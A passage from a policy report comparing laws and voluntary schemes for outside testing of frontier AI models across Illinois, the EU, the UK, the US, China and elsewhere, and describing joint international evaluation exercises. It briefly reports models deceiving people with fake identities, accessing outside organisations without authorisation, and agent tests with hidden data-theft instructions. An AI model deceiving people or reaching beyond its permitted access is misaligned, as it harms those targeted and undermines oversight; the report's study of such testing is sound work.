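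Developers must also report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 72 hours. The definition covers only deaths or injuries, harm from an actual catastrophe, and cases where a model deceives its own developer to get past controls in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Anthropic probably would not have had to report Claude Mythos 5's use of fake identities against an open-source maintainer during AISI's tests, because the model deceived an outsider rather than Anthropic and caused no known harm.

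### The EU's duty to bring in outsiders

The European Union's AI Act puts its strictest duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the Illinois threshold. These companies must evaluate their models, including with adversarial tests, and reduce the risks they find. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls the Act relatively vague about how to do this.

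The Act itself lets companies do the testing in-house. The duty to use outsiders comes from the Code of Practice, a voluntary document that companies can follow to show that they comply with the Act. The signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

The Code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, published by the European Commission, requires signatories to have qualified outside evaluators test a new model before it goes on the market. The tests must cover at least weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. A signatory can go ahead without outside evaluators if it has searched properly and found nobody qualified, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

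The Code also exempts a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one the company already knows well. The new model must score no higher than the older one, within a negligible margin, on tests of both general and dangerous abilities. The company must also have no reason to foresee the new model causing harm in a materially different way. A new flagship would almost always fail the first condition, so the exemption should mainly help smaller and cheaper models.

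Evaluators should get adequate access, which may include a model's activations, gradients and written reasoning, as well as the version with the fewest safeguards. Under the Code, 20 business days is enough time for most kinds of test.

After release, signatories must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of their model and to the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards. They can't retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules on responsible testing, and they normally can't delay publication of a finding for more than 30 business days after learning of it. These rules protect evaluators much better than requiring them to get OpenAI's written approval to publish.

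The Commission's AI Office will see far more than officials in Illinois will. By the time a model goes on the market, the signatory must normally give the office a full report, and can redact only what national security law requires. The report must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from every relevant test, so that officials can judge whether the questions measured what the company claims. Outside evaluators' own reports are included only as far as existing confidentiality agreements allow, so a restrictive contract could still keep some findings from the office.

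Like developers in Illinois, signatories set their own criteria for how much risk is acceptable, but the Code places some limits on them. The criteria will usually be measurable tiers of capability, including at least one the model has not yet reached, and they must leave a safety margin. A company whose model fails its own criteria must not release it until further safeguards have reduced the risk.

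### When the AI Office does the testing

*Article 92* of the EU AI Act (European Commission consolidated text) also allows the AI Office to evaluate a model itself, either because a company's documents are not enough to judge whether the company complies or to investigate a systemic risk. The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, adopted in July 2026, lists what the Commission can demand, including source code, model weights, the systems that host the model, and every level of access that the company's own employees have. No evaluator has reported getting this much access under a voluntary agreement. The Commission can also put evaluators' privacy ahead of security logging by ordering a company to switch off any logging that would reveal what the testers are doing.

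The rules on independence may conflict with the need for experience. When the European Commission appoints an expert, it must consider any contracts the expert has had with the developer or any other provider over at least the previous 12 months. Most people who have tested a frontier model before its release did so under such a contract. The Commission could still appoint them, since it only has to take the contracts into account, but the company under evaluation can object.

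The consequences are also heavier than in Illinois. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the Commission can demand safeguards, restrict a model or have it withdrawn, and fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of about €500 million could face a fine of €15 million in Europe, compared with $1 million for a first violation in Illinois. In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if the evidence suggests at first sight that the company has broken the law.

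These enforcement powers began on August 2, 2026. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the European Commission called informal technical discussions with companies its "first tool of choice" and said it would use the powers where those discussions were not sufficient. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. On September 11, a Commission spokesman told companies to get their house in order and said the Commission could even recall models, as Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*.

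Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both received requests about the summer's incidents after the EU AI Office found their voluntary disclosures insufficient. The incidents were the break-in at Hugging Face and the unauthorised access by Claude models to three outside organisations. In October, the Commission's executive vice-president Henna Virkkunen said the requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use the models.

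Legal experts disagree about whether the Act applies to these cases, partly because many of its duties concern models on the European market and both incidents happened during tests. If the companies win that argument, the EU's powers will be weakest for the unreleased models that embedded evaluators are supposed to watch.

Staffing is another limit. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 people in July. The independent experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter had wanted 100 people in the office's AI safety unit. A team of the current size can send letters to every major developer, but it could hardly evaluate each new flagship model in depth.

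### Voluntary testing by the British and American governments

The UK has the most experienced government testers, but no law gives them access to models, so the AI Security Institute (AISI) relies on agreements with developers. When Anthropic reportedly withheld Claude Mythos 5.1 from AISI before the model's release in September 2026, the institute had no statutory power to require access. The experts who drafted the EU chapter cited AISI as a model for recruiting technical staff, while noting that it "does not even have regulation to enforce".

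CAISI, its American counterpart, also relies on agreements, and signed new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on May 5, 2026. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that CAISI's 2024 partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic continue under revised terms. The new agreements allow testing before and after release, and developers may supply model versions with weaker safeguards or none, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026).

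CAISI does this testing in classified environments, as Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026) reports. Its staff can therefore use secret knowledge about weapons and cyberattacks that private evaluators couldn't have, but the public will probably learn little about the results. The agreements don't replace a public audit, and a developer that refuses to cooperate doesn't break any law.

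The day before CAISI announced the agreements, news outlets reported that the administration was considering an executive order on cybersecurity and on clearing new models before release. The White House has since influenced at least one release without a statute. OpenAI says it limited the first release of GPT-5.6 Sol in June at the government's request. Companies later pledged in a White House accord to work with outside auditors or evaluators. Requests and pledges can work quickly while the government and companies are on good terms, but they set no criteria for outsiders to judge whether the government should have intervened, and a later administration could drop them.

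### Bills in Congress and the states

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of a federal bill, the Great American AI Act. It would give CAISI's work a basis in law and have CAISI license independent verification organisations (IVOs). Large frontier developers would have to retain a licensed IVO twice a year.

As the Assembly committee summarizes it, the draft differs from Illinois's law in three important ways. The IVO would check whether the company's framework was adequate as well as whether the company had followed the law, so a company could not pass just by following a weak framework. The federal centre would receive and review the results and could refer cases to the Attorney General. IVOs would also have timely access to staff as well as to records and unredacted documents.

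A federal law along these lines could replace the Illinois audit, because the Illinois act allows a developer to comply by meeting a federal standard that requires substantially equivalent or stricter outside audits and incident reports.

New York has a law on frontier AI, the RAISE Act, but no audit requirement. The New York State Senate's *S. 10373* (2026), a bill that Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced in May, would add one. It resembles the Illinois act in that a "third party verifier" would check each year whether a large developer had followed its own framework. But it deals with several of the weaknesses in Illinois:

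- The verifier would identify parts of the framework that are too vague to check.
- It would assess whether the company's redactions were lawful, and whether the company's statements to the public or to officials conflicted with the verifier's findings.
- State officials could inspect the unredacted report on request.
- The verifier, rather than the company, would publish the summary, within 60 days of finishing its report.

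Companies could choose their own verifiers at first, as long as neither had a financial stake in the other. From 2029, they could use only verifiers accredited by the state. The state could also temporarily ban verifiers' former employees from working for a frontier developer. The maximum penalties would be the same as in Illinois. If this bill had been law in early 2026, a verifier would have had to compare Anthropic's public description of its 16-person survey with the underlying answers, provided the survey fell within the company's framework.

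Virginia and Connecticut have taken smaller steps towards IVOs. DLA Piper and Fathom, a leading advocate of IVOs, report that Virginia's law, enacted in April, only requires the state to study the idea. Legilist's *HB 797* (2026) summarises the law as a licensing system, but that seems to describe an earlier version of the bill.

Connecticut's legislature passed HB 5222, which includes a pilot programme for verifying AI products. The state's consumer protection department would approve up to five independent verification organisations (IVOs), and AI companies could volunteer to have their products verified. Companies that passed could use the result as supporting evidence if somebody sued them. That gives them a reason to take part but also to prefer a lenient IVO, which the state would have to guard against when approving IVOs. The University of Connecticut would evaluate the pilot and advise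 on whether to make it permanent.

### China, South Korea, Japan and Singapore

China's Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, require a company to carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities before it offers the public a service capable of influencing public opinion. The company can do the assessment itself or hire an outside firm. Officials also test the service before they accept the filing, and they can demand explanations of the training data and the algorithm.

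The technical standard for these assessments, first issued in 2024, sets pass marks. The company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk, and at least 90% of the model's answers to a sample of at least 1,000 of them must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it ought to refuse. It may refuse no more than 5% of a set it ought to answer, so a company can't pass with a model that refuses everything.

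Most of the 31 risks concern content, such as political material, discrimination and violations of privacy. The pass marks are unsuited to catastrophic misuse. If each attempt to get weapons instructions had an independent 5% chance of success, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have a more than 99% chance of succeeding at least once. The Measures also do not apply to models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public in mainland China, so they would not have covered most of the incidents that worried evaluators in 2026.

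South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, comes closer to the European approach. Developers of models trained with at least 10^26 operations must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life, and send the results to the science ministry. They don't have to use outside evaluators, although the act encourages voluntary certification. The ministry can order a company to correct a violation, but the largest administrative fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000). The government has promised a grace period of at least a year before it imposes any fines.

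Japan's 2025 law on promoting AI does not require testing and sets no penalties. It lets the government investigate harmful cases and advise companies, and the country's AI Safety Institute publishes voluntary guidance on red-teaming. Singapore has no general requirement for outside testing of frontier models either. Its government offers a voluntary testing framework, AI Verify, and has paired companies that use AI with specialist testing firms.

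### What companies and trade associations want

Anthropic's position has changed considerably since 2024, when it supported outside testing but thought the details needed years of experiment. In June 2026, Dario Amodei compared frontier models to aeroplanes and wrote that testing by a qualified third party should be compulsory for models above a certain threshold of computing power. The tests would cover cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. The government would be able to block or reverse the release of a model that failed.

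The model law that Anthropic published alongside the essay is milder on independent evaluation. Within six months of the law taking effect, developers would have to begin regularly engaging an independent evaluator to examine their models, ask questions and publish a review of their latest risk report. The review would cover the company's reasoning and redactions and state any disagreement about the level of risk. METR already does almost exactly this for Anthropic, so the rule would require very little extra work from Anthropic, while a rival that has never written a risk report would have to start from scratch.

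Both Anthropic and OpenAI supported the Illinois bill. Large developers have reasons to support it besides safety. They already publish frameworks, the penalties are small, and one rule copied from state to state is easier to follow than fifty different ones. Their support still makes it hard for other companies to argue that a yearly audit is unworkable.

Trade associations have been more hostile. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet, TechCA and the Computer & Communications Industry Association opposed AB 1405, describing the AI auditing field as "virtually non-existent". They argued that auditors first need recognised credentials, professional duties of confidentiality, clear standards, and a body that can punish misconduct. The Chamber later objected to the expert commission in a draft of SB 813, arguing that no seven people could know enough to set standards for medicine, finance,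 infrastructure and every other field.

The objection about standards is a fair criticism of Illinois, which requires audits from 2028 but lets companies decide who is competent to do them. It is a weaker argument for waiting, because few firms will train auditors before audits are required, and the bill the associations opposed was designed to create some of the accountability they said was missing. New York's bill addresses the problem by phasing in accreditation about a year after the first audits.

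In Europe, a submission in the German parliament's lobbying register, *Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2504080025*, asked the drafters of the EU Code to make outside assessment voluntary because the AI Act allows either internal or external testing. The final Code kept the requirement and its exceptions. That argument still matters for companies that don't sign the Code, since they can try to show by other means that their own testing is enough.

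### Promises or a public standard

The table compares the main rules and proposals as of early December 2026.

| Instrument | Outside check | Measured against | Access | Who sees the full result | After a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois act | Audit every year from 2028 | The act's requirements and the developer's own framework | All necessary materials | Developer and auditor | State can sue for up to $1 million, then $3 million |
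| EU Code of Practice | Tests before release, with two exceptions | Developer's own risk criteria, within common rules | The model, including internals where appropriate | AI Office gets the developer's report; evaluators' reports depend on contracts | No release until the risk is acceptable |
| EU AI Act, Article 92 | Tests when the AI Office sees a need | The Act's duties; systemic risk | Up to that of employees, including weights | The Commission | Safeguards, withdrawal, or a fine of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |
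| UK and US institutes | Voluntary tests | The institutes' own methods | Negotiated | Institute, and usually the developer | No legal consequence |
| New York bill | Audit every year | Developer's own framework, public statements and redactions | All necessary materials | Developer and verifier; state can inspect | State can sue for up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| Draft federal act | Audit twice a year | The act's requirements and the adequacy of the framework | Documents, staff and records | Federal centre receives the results | Referral to the Attorney General |
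| China's Measures | Official review before public launch | A national standard with pass marks | The service, with explanations of data and algorithm | The authorities | No filing, so no lawful launch |
| South Korea's act | None required | Statutory duties | Not applicable | Ministry gets the developer's own results | Order to correct, then a small fine |

Illinois audits companies against their own promises, and New York's bill would do the same, whereas China tests products against a state-written standard. An audit of promises can begin before anyone agrees on how to measure danger, and the company can improve its framework as the science changes. But this approach can penalize companies that promise more. Suppose one developer promises 20 days of outside testing for every release and does only 15 for one of them, while another promises nothing specific and does no outside testing at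 all. The auditor would have to report a deviation at the first company and might give the second a clean report.

A public standard treats both companies alike and can stop a dangerous release, as Amodei calls for in his comparison with aviation, but it is difficult to write. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes that evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want remain very hard to build. Tests also become outdated quickly. If a legislature had made AISI's Zero Energy range the limit for hacking ability, GPT-5.6 Sol would have passed easily and both Astra models would have failed every time. Lawmakers would still have had to decide whether failing meant a ban, stronger safeguards or release only to trusted users.

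The EU Code lies between these designs because companies set the acceptable level of risk but must follow common rules on how to test for it. American states could adopt similar testing rules without setting an acceptable level of risk themselves. They could require every company to commit in its framework to outside testing of each new flagship model, for at least 20 business days, on a version with its safeguards off. An auditor could check all of this from dated records.

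## Joint testing and learning between countries

In October and November 2024, government institutes in the United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on the same set of primary-school maths problems. Anyone can download the model's weights, so no institute had better access than the others, but the scores they measured differed by more than five percentage points. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) ran this test as a trial for joint work and followed it with two larger exercises.

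| Exercise | Led by | Models | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, November 2024 | US, UK, Singapore | Llama 3.1 405B | Maths, reading, and knowledge in 14 languages |
| Multilingual and cyber, February 2025 | Singapore, Japan, UK | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 | Five kinds of harm in ten languages; hacking tasks |
| Agents, July 2025 | Singapore, UK | Unnamed | Fraud and data leaks in nine languages; hacking tasks |

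### Three institutes, three scores

In the maths test, all three institutes gave the model eight worked examples and had it reason step by step. The model scored 96.4% in the American run, 94.8% in the British run and 89.9% in Singapore's. The teams then exchanged code and logs and read the transcripts together. They found that their software set different limits on answer length and extracted the final answer differently. After these differences were corrected, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%. A regulator with a pass mark of 90% would have failed the model on Singapore's first result and passed it on the other two.

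In a reading test that included unanswerable questions, the institutes deliberately used different prompts. The American team had the model reason first and spent extra time tuning the instructions. The team scored 82.7 on a measure combining precision and recall, compared with 77.5 for Singapore and 73.3 for the UK. Nobody had made a mistake this time, and each score is correct for its prompt. The group, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, advises evaluators to grade every model's answers in the same way, but to let prompts vary if they want to know the best a model can do.

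### Safeguards in ten languages

For the second exercise, members translated more than 6,000 prompts about crime, privacy, intellectual property and jailbreaking. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that human annotators found an average of 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable, and 73.7% of the other's. Every language came within roughly 10–15% of the English results. Safeguards against jailbreaks were the weakest, especially outside English. On privacy, though, one model did about 14 points worse in English than in its best other language.

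The institutes also had a third model grade the answers. It disagreed with the human annotators on 18.9% of the Japanese answers and 15.0% of the Telugu ones. In many of these cases, it had accepted an answer that began with a warning but then gave harmful content. These disagreement rates are larger than most of the differences between languages, so an institute that relied on the automated grader alone could easily conclude that a model's safeguards were strong when the grader had missed harmful answers.

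Canada's annotators found a difference in copyright law that affected one prompt, which was meant to test whether a model would help violate copyright and involved T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. Eliot's copyright expired in Canada in 2016, so a helpful answer would not have broken the law there.

### Agents that fail safely

In the third exercise, the institutes tested two models with access to tools on 156 tasks per language. Some tasks were openly malicious, and others were harmless but contained hidden instructions to steal data or money. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that one model passed 46% of the tasks on average and the other 23%. These figures understate how safe the models were, because a model also failed if it refused a harmless task or, on some tasks, couldn't use the tools.

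Incompetence could also make a model look safe. On tasks involving sensitive information, the weaker model's pass rate was eight points higher in Farsi than in English, so a regulator who saw only that figure would have concluded that the model was safer in Farsi. Canada's institute concluded that the model was worse at following the attackers' instructions in Farsi and that its tools failed more often. The institute expects models to become less safe in Farsi as they get better at it.

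The UK, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran the hacking tests on two other models. A keyword search found signs of a fault in the test environment in 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's. In one task, four of ten attempts failed because the instructions named a file that didn't exist. Doubling the token budget from 2.5 million to 5 million produced almost no extra successes, but that result was soon out of date, as AISI later found stronger models still improving at 100 million tokens.

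### Who ran the models

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined what each of the ten members did in the three exercises. The institutes that led an exercise also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Kenya and Canada have no documented model runs in any of them. For the agent exercise, Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks, but Singapore ran them and supplied the scoring system.

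The division of work matters for quality because the automated graders were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenya's staff were well placed to notice errors in Kiswahili but had little control over the grader. Adan and colleagues can't tell whether Kenya and Canada chose their role, and they don't claim that this division caused the errors. They recommend that every participant get direct access to the models and lead at least one part of the work.

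They found no published joint exercise after July 2025. The network has turned to writing guidance, and plans to cover agents next.

### From Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Kimi K3

The UK and US AI safety institutes agreed in April 2024 to test models jointly, share access and exchange staff, according to UK AISI's *Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership*. Late that year they tested two models before release, Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes' first 'joint' test results* (2024) quotes the institutes describing the Claude tests as "separate but complementary". Such tests cover more ground than one institute could alone, but they do little to check either institute's results, which would require both to measure the same thing.

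In 2025 the two institutes worked with Anthropic and OpenAI to find weaknesses in safeguards. AISI published its 2026 tests of Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 under its own name. The institutes next published a joint test in July 2026, of the Chinese model Kimi K3 from Moonshot AI.

They released their results a week after Kimi K3's launch, just before Moonshot was due to publish the weights. In one test, ExploitBench, models try to turn 41 known flaws in part of the Chrome browser into working attacks. Shen (2026) reports in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that Kimi K3 scored 32.2%, compared with an average of 76.2% for the top American models. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, running code of its choice, which the best models managed on about 20 of the 41 flaws.

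*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones, AISI's simulated company network, in one of ten attempts, and that the model's safeguards did not stop the attempts. UK AISI and CAISI ran only a few tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model, and they estimated its overall hacking ability from ExploitBench alone.

The comparison soon went out of date. On December 8, UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that Moonshot's next model matched Anthropic's June model on three new cyber ranges. Anyone can download Kimi K3.1 Pro, and Moonshot can't recall the copies.

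### How far behind is DeepSeek?

CAISI has also tested Chinese models on its own, including Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025 and DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. DeepSeek's own results put V4 level with American models that were about two months old, but CAISI (2026) estimated that it was about eight months behind.

CAISI first reproduced DeepSeek's score for V4 on a public science test, to make sure it was running the model properly. CAISI and DeepSeek differed mainly in their choice of tests. V4 nearly matched the best American models in mathematics, but scored 44% on CAISI's private software test, where GPT-5.5 scored 78%. CAISI had committed to its tests in advance, so it couldn't pick the ones on which V4 did badly.

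To combine the tests, CAISI treats models like students sitting the same exam. The chance that a model solves a task depends on the difference between its ability, θ, and the task's difficulty, δ:

*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − δ)))

CAISI then converts ability into points, and every additional 200 points triples a model's odds of success on a task. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 scored 800. That 460-point lead multiplies the odds by 3^2.3, or about 12.5, so on a task where V4 had an even chance, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time.

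The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also tested V4 and found that recent open models, including V4, performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier. This doesn't necessarily contradict CAISI's eight-month estimate, because AISI measured only hacking, while CAISI averaged five fields and compared Chinese models with American ones. But a minister who heard both figures without the definitions could easily think one institute had made a mistake.

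### Testing in China, Singapore and Japan

Official Chinese tests deal mostly with content, but Chinese researchers also study the dangers that concern Western evaluators. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing-based safety organisation, published a framework with two kinds of threshold. A model that crosses a "yellow line" needs stronger safeguards, and development or release should halt if it crosses a "red line".

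The laboratory tested Chinese and American models against these lines. It found that none had crossed a red line, or the yellow line for hacking or automated AI research. Most had crossed the yellow line for persuasion, and the laboratory couldn't rule out the same for biology and chemistry. The models are now old, but the risk categories are close enough to Western ones for the two sides to compare methods.

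Singapore has concentrated on testing products built with AI. In 2025 its Global AI Assurance Pilot matched 17 organisations that used generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. The firms often had to create their own test data because nothing suitable existed, and they learned to check the steps inside an application as well as its final answer. This experience is useful for auditing a product such as a hospital's chatbot, but less useful for assessing whether a frontier model could help someone make a weapon.

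Japan's AI Safety Institute published a red-teaming guide in 2024 for companies that develop or provide systems based on language models. The guide covers planning, carrying out attacks, reporting the results and making improvements. A company new to red-teaming could follow it, but frontier developers would need much more specialised attacks.

### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its internal safety tests on the other's public models, with some external safeguards relaxed, and they published the results in August. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini for flattery, self-preservation, help with misuse and attempts to undermine oversight. It found that the two reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, were at least as well aligned overall as its own models. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were much more willing to help with dangerous requests.

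OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Both models were good at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them, but they resisted jailbreaks less well than o3. On questions designed to draw out false statements, they declined to answer up to 70% of the time. As a result, they made few mistakes but were less useful than a model that declined only when its answer would have been wrong.

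A rival has expertise that few outside evaluators have, tests that the developer hasn't used to improve its model, and a commercial reason to find faults. The comparison with each company's own models was probably slightly unfair, because staff know better how to prompt models they built. That same summer, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's ordinary access to Claude over alleged breaches of its terms, but said it would keep access open for safety testing. An exchange like this depends on both companies' goodwill, and neither company is as independent as an outside evaluator.

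### How methods travel

Shared software has probably done more than any agreement to make tests comparable. In 2024, AISI publicly released Inspect, a testing framework that gives evaluators a common way to define tasks, run a model with tools, score the results and log every step. CAISI used Inspect's built-in agent to test DeepSeek V4. The United States did not take part in the 2025 agent exercise, but the participating institutes ran their hacking tests in Inspect with code that CAISI wrote.

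Common software also saves time. In the pilot, the institutes had to reconcile their settings afterwards. For the second exercise's hacking tests, they agreed on prompts before they started, which made the review faster, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025). But everyone who uses the same software inherits the same mistakes. If three institutes import a task with the wrong file name, their results will agree but all be wrong.

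Countries also learn from each other through written guidance, though more slowly. The network's July 2026 document builds on a draft from NIST, CAISI's parent agency, so evaluators in the nine other members now have guidance based partly on American practice. The document is voluntary for now but could become the basis of an international standard. Common reporting formats such as STREAM also help readers in other countries see what a developer left out of its report.

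Testers know things that documents omit, such as how long to keep trying before deciding that a model can't do something. The agreement between the UK and the US includes staff exchanges for this reason. The UK has since signed an agreement with Australia and a joint statement with Germany. Companies can also spread testing practices between countries, and Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* describes partnerships with both CAISI and AISI. A developer that has to satisfy several governments has good reason to want one test that they all accept.

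### Relying on another country's test

Regulators in other fields routinely accept each other's findings. Under an OECD system dating from 1981, member countries accept one another's safety data on chemicals if the laboratory followed agreed methods and passed government inspections. The European Union and the United States also rely on each other's inspections of drug factories, but each first spent years assessing the other's inspectors. The AI network has begun to agree on methods, but its guidance doesn't oblige any member to accept another's results.

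If the EU's AI Office wanted to rely on AISI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra solved the Zero Energy cyber range in all 12 completed runs, it would first need proof that AISI had tested the same model that is sold in Europe. The result also doesn't show how well the model's cyber safeguards protect European customers, because AISI had switched them off.

The AI Office would then need the logs, the scoring code and a description of the range's defences, because the institutes in the pilot found the cause of their disagreement only by reading one another's code and transcripts. The Office would also need OpenAI's permission to receive anything AISI had promised to keep confidential, and AISI's agreement to report any later correction.

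Finally, the office should repeat a few runs itself. Five would cost about $840, at a median of $168 each. Their main purpose would be to confirm that the set-up works as AISI described, because five more successes would raise the 95% lower bound on the success rate only from 78% to 84%. One failure wouldn't prove AISI wrong, since at least one of five runs would fail about 71% of the time if the true rate were 78%.

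A failed run proves less than a successful one, so the office would need more evidence to rely on a reassuring result. It would have to ask whether AISI had given the model enough time, tokens and working tools.

Language differences would make a safeguard test harder to reuse than a capability test. The EU has 24 official languages, and the network's two safety exercises covered only two of them, English and French. The AI Office could reasonably accept a capability result from London and still run its own attacks in Polish or Greek.

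### Secrecy, thresholds and rivalry

The network avoided most problems of secrecy by testing mainly models that anyone could download and by leaving model names off many of its results. Release decisions, however, involve confidential models and dangerous knowledge. When the British and American institutes published their tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the biology results came only from the American institute. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises a proposal by Canada's institute to publish as much as possible while withholding jailbreak details and datasets on weapons and hacking. That is a reasonable rule for public reports, but a foreign regulator would need some of the withheld material.

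CAISI does some of its testing in classified environments, so foreign officials can see those results only if they hold a clearance that the United States recognises and are covered by an agreement to share the information. Britain has exchanged intelligence with the United States for decades, but Kenya and the EU's AI Office would probably find it much harder to get the same material, even though both belong to the international network of AI safety institutes.

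Countries set different compute thresholds for regulating models, so one country may have no foreign test to rely on. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations falls under the EU's strictest rules but below the thresholds in Illinois and South Korea. Even when two countries test the same model, one may treat a result as a reason for stronger safeguards and the other as a reason to stop the release. They could still share the measurement if they reported it separately from the decision.

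Rivalry is the hardest obstacle to remove. China is not a member of the network. CAISI (2026) wrote in February that it would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network's discussions, as well as for good measurement. CAISI's first evaluation of DeepSeek, in 2025, measured both security weaknesses and how often the models repeated Chinese Communist Party narratives. A Chinese regulator would be unlikely to accept such a report as neutral, even if its security tests were sound.

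CAISI's later practices of choosing its tests in advance and reproducing the developer's own score address this kind of suspicion well. Open weights also help, because an institute in Singapore or Nairobi can download Kimi K3.1 Pro and check AISI's result without asking Moonshot, if AISI shares the cyber ranges and someone pays for the computing.
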